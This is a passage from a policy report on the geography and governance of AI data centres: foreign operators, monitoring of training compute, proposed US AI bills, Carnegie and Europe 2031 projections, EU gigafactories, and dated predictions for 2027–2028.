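A country can host a large share of a developer's computing and still depend on a foreign company to run it. To find out how common this is, Richardson and colleagues searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them. They used an AI search tool to find news reports, government announcements and industry documents, then checked the information by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran a site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

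The projects had a total recorded value of about $360 billion. The next table shows who operated them, by value.

| Operator | All projects | Projects described as AI |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

The researchers put the foreign-operated share at about 53 per cent, but this counts Chinese companies as foreign even in China. Excluding those companies' sites in China lowers the share to about 49 per cent. The true share could be much higher, since American companies ran about three-quarters, by value, of the sites whose operator the researchers could identify.

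The data is also old for such a fast-growing industry. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus and the site in Narvik, Norway, were announced. The list includes planned projects, some of which may never open, and Chinese projects were hard to find. The study is therefore better evidence that foreign operation is common than of exactly how common it is today.

The operator's nationality matters because international law lets a country regulate its own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

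Richardson and colleagues combine their results with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the rest, they estimate that the American government may have a legal claim over about 76 per cent of the total, or 80 per cent of AI computing. Epoch AI's newer figures give a similar total of about 82 per cent, if 72 per cent of AI computing is in the United States and American companies run 56 per cent of the 18 per cent outside the United States and China.

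Several governments can have legal claims on one site, so a claim does not guarantee control. At Narvik, Norway has authority over the territory. Britain has some authority over Nscale, one of the site's developers. The United States has authority over Microsoft, which is renting the computing there, and over exports of the Nvidia chips. If Norway ordered Microsoft to release a customer's records and an American court forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law or persuade the two governments to settle the matter. The outcome would depend on what each government could do to Microsoft, and the American government could do much more.

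Export controls are weak once chips have arrived, but the United States can partly make up for this through its authority over operators. Richardson and colleagues say operators may be the country's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after chip controls. A host that wants to avoid American authority could choose a local operator, but might then get a less capable data centre. The host would probably still need American chips, which were used in every AI project in the study whose chips the researchers could identify.

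### What an operator could record

Operators could also help governments monitor how companies use computing power. In 2024 the researcher Lennart Heim and several colleagues proposed that operators keep records, check whether AI companies honour their commitments on computing, and enforce government rules. Governments use banks in a similar way to detect money laundering. Like a bank, an operator already deals with the customer and can refuse service.

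How much an operator knows depends on what it provides. TeraWulf will run the buildings at Hawesville, but Anthropic will pay for the servers, so TeraWulf could report how much electricity the servers use and perhaps little else. Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, so it can more easily record how many Anthropic uses and for how long.

A government could estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips a customer uses and how long it uses them. Suppose a customer uses 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The total would be about 310 trillion trillion operations, three times the level at which the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule controlled a model's weights. The host would know that someone could have trained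 a powerful model there, and could ask the customer about it.

The customer might reply that it had used the chips to answer users' questions. The site's pattern of electricity use could help test that claim. Cruzes describes training as drawing power in bursts and inference as drawing it more steadily. But one site can do both at once, and someone would still have to test the model to find out what it has learned or whether it is dangerous, because the meter can't show either.

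A customer could also hide a large training run by dividing it among operators in several countries, so that no host saw all of it. This would make the training slower and more complicated, but a company determined to avoid attention might accept that. Hosts would have to share their records to detect such a run.

Operators have their own reasons to be discreet. Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. These companies also compete for customers who don't want a government to know their plans. A host that relied on operators' records would need the right to audit those records, and a foreign operator might say its home country's law prevented it from cooperating.

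### What Congress could demand of the company

A government with authority over the developer can ask to examine the model itself, wherever the company trained it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major bills proposed in Congress that would allow this, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

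The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a set level of human oversight.

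Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, but would leave the evaluation to independent organisations. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use outside evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.

Kentucky's order has no provisions like these. An evaluator at a developer's headquarters could test a model trained in Kentucky, Norway or the Emirates, so the company could not avoid the test by training elsewhere. It would have to move its business out of American jurisdiction, which would be far harder than changing data centres.

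Even if Congress passes one of the bills, it may take effect slowly. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. The White House is moving faster on a narrower demand. It has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

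American states could still make their own demands of developers, because none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Earlier proposals would have left states less room. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

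If Congress leaves the states free to act, Kentucky could pass a model safety law that applied to any developer doing business there, whether or not the state hosted a data centre. Hosting one would, however, give the state something to withhold from a company that refused to comply.

### Can a smaller host make a difference?

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have a real influence on whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. One reason it gives is that developers might train powerful models there, far from their headquarters. These countries often have governments eager for investment and cheaper land than rich countries, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than 1,000 megawatts of data centres in India over ten years. The host country's rules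 would matter if a developer needed one of those sites to train a dangerous model.

The 2023 paper used an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts to hold a computer capable of training the most advanced models, and that between 325 and 1,400 sites worldwide were large enough. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 can now draw more than 100 times that minimum. The paper also predicted that countries like India would probably keep their access to the best chips. The American licence requirement of November 2026 covers Singapore and Brazil, but not India.

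A government that is eager for investment might attract a cluster, but it will find it harder to impose conditions on the developer. If it has offered cheap land and tax breaks to win the project, it is unlikely to risk losing it by insisting on safety tests, especially if the developer has only 5 per cent of its computing there.

If the United States placed strict limits on training, a small host with enough chips and no such limits could still attract developers who wanted to avoid them. An American company would find it difficult to train there, because the United States has authority over the developer, the operator and the chip supply. A Chinese developer renting from a local operator would be harder to stop, although it has few large sites to choose from for now.

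Three of the paper's four arguments don't depend on hosting a cluster. Developers hire people in poorer countries to rate models' answers during training, programmers there can adapt models that anyone may download, and their governments help write international rules. These sources of influence may last longer than an advantage in land or electricity.

Abungu and colleagues also suggest that countries could act in coalitions. Eight hosts, each with 5 per cent of a developer's computing, would together have the same 40 per cent as the large host in the example. They would have to avoid undercutting one another, which governments competing for smelters seldom managed. A shared rule on record-keeping would be more likely to succeed than a shared demand for safety tests, because a developer would save little by moving to a country without the rule.

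## Where are the next large clusters likely to go?

Most of the largest clusters will probably be in the United States until at least 2028, because companies have already started building them there. Which countries come next depends on conditions that could change within a year or two, including queues for grid connections, the war in the Gulf and American export rules.

### How Carnegie ranks ten countries

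Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their Carnegie model to estimate what the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates came first, about 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States in second place. Finland and Canada followed, then India, and Germany came last.

Each valuation covers twelve years of operation and what the data centre would be worth afterwards. In the model, the owner rents out Nvidia chips for $10 an hour at first and for less as newer ones appear. The chips are in use 70 per cent of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. Future income is discounted by about 6 per cent a year, so $100 received a year from now is worth about $94 today.

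Speed explains most of the ranking. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the average for two projects, one that waits for the grid and one that starts on its own gas generators. In the United States, the project that waits takes 30 months and the one that starts on gas takes 18. Starting on gas may get harder, since GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, is sold out through 2028. If every American project had to wait for the grid, the average there would rise from 24 months to 30.

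The gaps between the leading countries are small. The Emirates' lead is equivalent to about a 2 per cent difference in income. A further year's delay would drop the United States to fifth. A long war that delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs would put the Emirates sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States. If both setbacks happened at once, Finland, Canada and India would rank above the two current leaders.

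The ranking is less useful for the largest clusters, because a country that can quickly find 100 megawatts may not be able to find 1,000 in one place. The model also assumes that a data centre earns the same everywhere, and it leaves out chip licences. The timelines outside the United States are based on few projects. For example, the estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India relies mainly on two data centres built by one company.

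### A projection of regional shares

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the capacity of the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30,000 megawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370,000 in 2031. The United States would have just under 70 per cent of that capacity, China 15 per cent, Europe slightly more than 5 per cent and all other countries 11 per cent. These are shares of electrical power, and they overstate China's share of computing because its chips do less computing per megawatt.

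The forecast assumes that growth will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are in short supply. It also assumes that companies will build most of the European projects they have announced. Europe's share would rise to 8 per cent in 2028 and then fall back as other regions grew faster.

The American figure, about 255,000 megawatts, is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting the other regions. Epoch AI equates 30,000 megawatts with about 5 per cent of American generating capacity, so 255,000 megawatts would be more than 40 per cent. The United States would have to build power stations very quickly, or the growth would have to happen elsewhere or not at all.

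The forecast for the remaining countries also looks high. Their 11 per cent would be about 41,000 megawatts, but the largest announced projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24,000, and developers may never build some of them.

### The main candidates

The table compares seven possible locations. The entries for political risk, and for power price where there is no figure, are rough judgements.

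| Location | Time to power | Access to American chips | Main political risk | Power price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 24 months | No licence needed | Local votes and state pauses | About $75 per megawatt-hour |
| Canada | Roughly 2–3 years | Usually no licence | American tax on building abroad | Low where hydropower is available |
| Nordic countries | Roughly 2–3 years in Finland | Usually no licence | American tax on building abroad | Low, especially in the north |
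| Gulf | 22 months in the Emirates before the war | Exemption, quota or licence, depending on the buyer | Attack | Low |
| China's interior | About 20 months at Horinger | Barred or restricted | Tighter American controls | Low |
| India | 39 months on the grid | Not covered by November's licence rule | Disputes over land and power lines | Medium |
| Brazil | No reliable estimate | Licence needed since November | Refusal of a licence | Low to medium |

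The United States has by far the most construction under way. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list of planned capacity are all American, and work has started on all of them. Together they would have about 9,100 megawatts for computing equipment. The largest, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, should be complete in the second quarter of 2028, with 2,263 megawatts. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4,000 megawatts by mid-2028, so growth will slow unless someone soon starts a much larger project.

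In the Gulf, contractors are building only part of what governments have announced. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but work began on only 1,000 megawatts, and the rest is still only planned. According to The Straits Times, the first phase should continue at the original site, near an air base that hosts American troops. Zanon (2026) points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

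Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than 6,000 megawatts and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). At Abilene's cost per megawatt, the full plan would cost about $160 billion, so the initial raise would cover less than 2 per cent of it.

The Nordic countries have a smaller but firmer project in Narvik, where Microsoft has signed a contract for computing. Canada is politically the safest alternative to the United States, and Europe 2031 lists two announced projects there, of 2,400 and 1,200 megawatts. Sites of that size are more likely in Alberta, which has abundant gas, than in Quebec, which rations new grid connections.

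India could become a much stronger candidate if it built faster. In the Carnegie model, cutting a year from its timeline would lift it from fifth place to second. Europe 2031 lists Indian announcements of 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 megawatts, and Google announced a $15 billion AI campus in Visakhapatnam in 2025. But announced data centres in India can take a long time to build. The company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

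Brazil has announced data centre projects of 1,500 and 1,000 megawatts. Its hydropower attracted smelters after the oil shocks, but companies now also need an American licence to fill a data centre there with chips. In China's interior, builders work quickly but good chips are scarce, which is the opposite of India's problem.

### If chips became cheap

Power prices would influence location more if chips were much cheaper. At a site like Abilene, computing equipment accounts for about $22 billion of the $32 billion cost, and replacing it every four years costs $5.6 billion a year. If the site averaged 70 per cent of its 1,200 megawatts, paying $45 per megawatt-hour instead of $75 would save about $220 million a year, or 4 per cent of the yearly cost of the equipment. If chips cost a quarter as much, the same saving would be 16 per cent.

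Chips might become plentiful if manufacturers removed other bottlenecks, such as the memory shortage. Europe 2031 estimates that the chip-printing machines available by 2031 could in theory produce more than twice the capacity it forecasts. Customers might also buy less computing than data centre owners expect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable.

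The closest parallel in smelting is the oil shocks of the 1970s, when power prices diverged enough that companies built new plants in Australia, Brazil and Canada. If chips became cheap, new clusters would also tend to go where power is cheap, but only to places that could still get American permission to import US chips or could buy enough Chinese ones.

### If one training run could use distant sites

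Developers already combine chips in different data centres for training. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model that way. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its Atlanta campus would work as a single system with its Wisconsin campus, roughly 1,000 kilometres away.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange so much data. Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in two bytes. Sending an update for all of them over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging updates after every step would more than double the training time. If the sites worked separately for 500 steps between exchanges, the transfers would add only 0.3 per cent.

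In 2023 Google DeepMind tested DiLoCo, a method for training one model across separate sites. It worked about as well as ordinary training while exchanging data 500 times less often, but the models were tiny by frontier standards. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with ten billion parameters, still far smaller than the leading models, on computers across three continents. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that developers could spread a 10,000-megawatt training run over sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expected them to build very large single sites first.

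Developers may eventually have to split their largest training runs across several sites. The computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continued, and the largest site started with twice the capacity that the largest run needed, the largest run would need all of the largest site's capacity after about 20 months.

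Splitting training across sites would free AI developers from needing one large power supply, much as long-distance power lines freed aluminium companies from building beside waterfalls. Sites of 100 to 300 megawatts would become useful for frontier training, including many in the Nordic countries and some old smelters. But splitting training might not move much computing abroad, because American developers could also use small amounts of spare power at home.

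### If building slowed in the United States

A few local bans, like those voters approved in November, would mostly move projects to other American towns. But in the Carnegie model, a year's delay across the whole country would put the United States behind four other countries. Canada would probably gain first, because it is close to American contractors and, unlike the Emirates, is not under threat of attack.

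The nearest precedent is Japan. When it closed its smelters, its companies built new ones in Brazil and elsewhere and kept a share of the metal. American AI companies could likewise build clusters abroad and keep a share of the computing capacity, unless President Trump's proposed tax made that too expensive.

An agreed limit on AI development would send fewer clusters abroad than a ban on data centres if the limit covered American companies' models wherever the companies trained them, as the SAFE AI Act's limits would.

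American utilities could also speed up building by using the grid more flexibly. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres reduced their demand on the grid for 1 per cent of the time, the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110,000 megawatts of new data centres. Developers that accept such reductions might offset some of the delay.

### If governments paid for capacity

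The European Union is trying to attract large clusters with public money. In July 2026 its supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, opened a competition to build up to seven "AI gigafactories" (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

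These sites are small by American standards. At the ratio used earlier for the Gulf, 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would draw about 290 megawatts. All seven at their minimum size would together draw about 1,700 megawatts, less than Microsoft plans for its Wisconsin campus.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that each gigafactory will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Public bodies will support the gigafactories mainly by promising to buy computing time, which should make it easier for the builders to borrow. A promise to buy electricity for Iceland's first smelter made it easier to borrow for the Búrfell dam in the same way.

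Most of the public money is not yet certain. The plan relies on up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). But the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states should match. The rest of the public money depends on a long-term budget that they have not yet agreed on.

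Bids were originally due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) set a deadline of 3 December for one group and extended the other to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets. The organisers want the winners to start operating within 18 months of selection, which is less than half the time a typical German project takes in the Carnegie model. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target.

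One bid, from Nokia, Nscale, the Swedish telecoms company Telia and two other firms, would spread the chips over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). If 100,000 chips were divided equally, each country would need only about 70 megawatts. Such sites would be easier to connect to the grid but poorly suited to a frontier training run, unless developers learned to split a run across sites.

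Europe's AI gigafactories resemble the smelters that Britain encouraged in the 1960s. Britain also wanted an industry it lacked, and it planned the smelters around nuclear power that cost much more than expected. Europe's plan depends on future budgets and on American chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

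A much larger European programme could still change where clusters are built. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe reaches 15 per cent of the world's capacity in 2031 and the American share falls by about nine percentage points. Europe would need roughly 35,000 megawatts more than in the main forecast, and the seven gigafactories at minimum size would provide about a twentieth of the extra capacity.

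### Six predictions

These predictions and probabilities are this report's own judgement, made in December 2026. Predictions that rely on an Epoch AI estimate will be judged by its published central figure.

| Prediction | Measure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Abu Dhabi campus has at least 500 megawatts running on 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power | 30% |
| China's largest site has less than a fifth of the computing capacity of the largest American one on 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents | 85% |
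| By 31 December 2027, a leading developer reports training one model across sites at least 500 kilometres apart | The developer's own publication, giving the sites or the distance | 50% |
| The world's five largest AI data centres are all in the United States on 31 December 2028 | Epoch AI's ranking by IT power running | 85% |
| A site outside the United States and China has at least 1,000 megawatts running by 31 December 2028 | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power | 30% |
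| An EU gigafactory chosen in the current competition is running at least 75,000 advanced AI chips by 31 December 2028 | An announcement by its operator or EuroHPC JU | 15% |

The Abu Dhabi prediction is the best test of how much American permission matters. If the campus is still small at the end of 2027, war, financing or slow construction will be a more likely reason than export controls, because the licence exemption is in place. If it passes 500 megawatts despite the threat of attack, quick power and access to chips will have outweighed a danger that would have deterred most smelter owners.

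China's result depends mainly on Huawei's chip production, since Horinger had only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November 2026. A site with a fifth of the leading American cluster's capacity would suggest that China had made, imported or smuggled many more good chips.

The prediction about distant training sites has even odds mostly because developers may use such sites without publishing the details. The gigafactory prediction has low odds because even a project that met the 18-month target would have only a few months to spare, and it might open with fewer than 75,000 chips.
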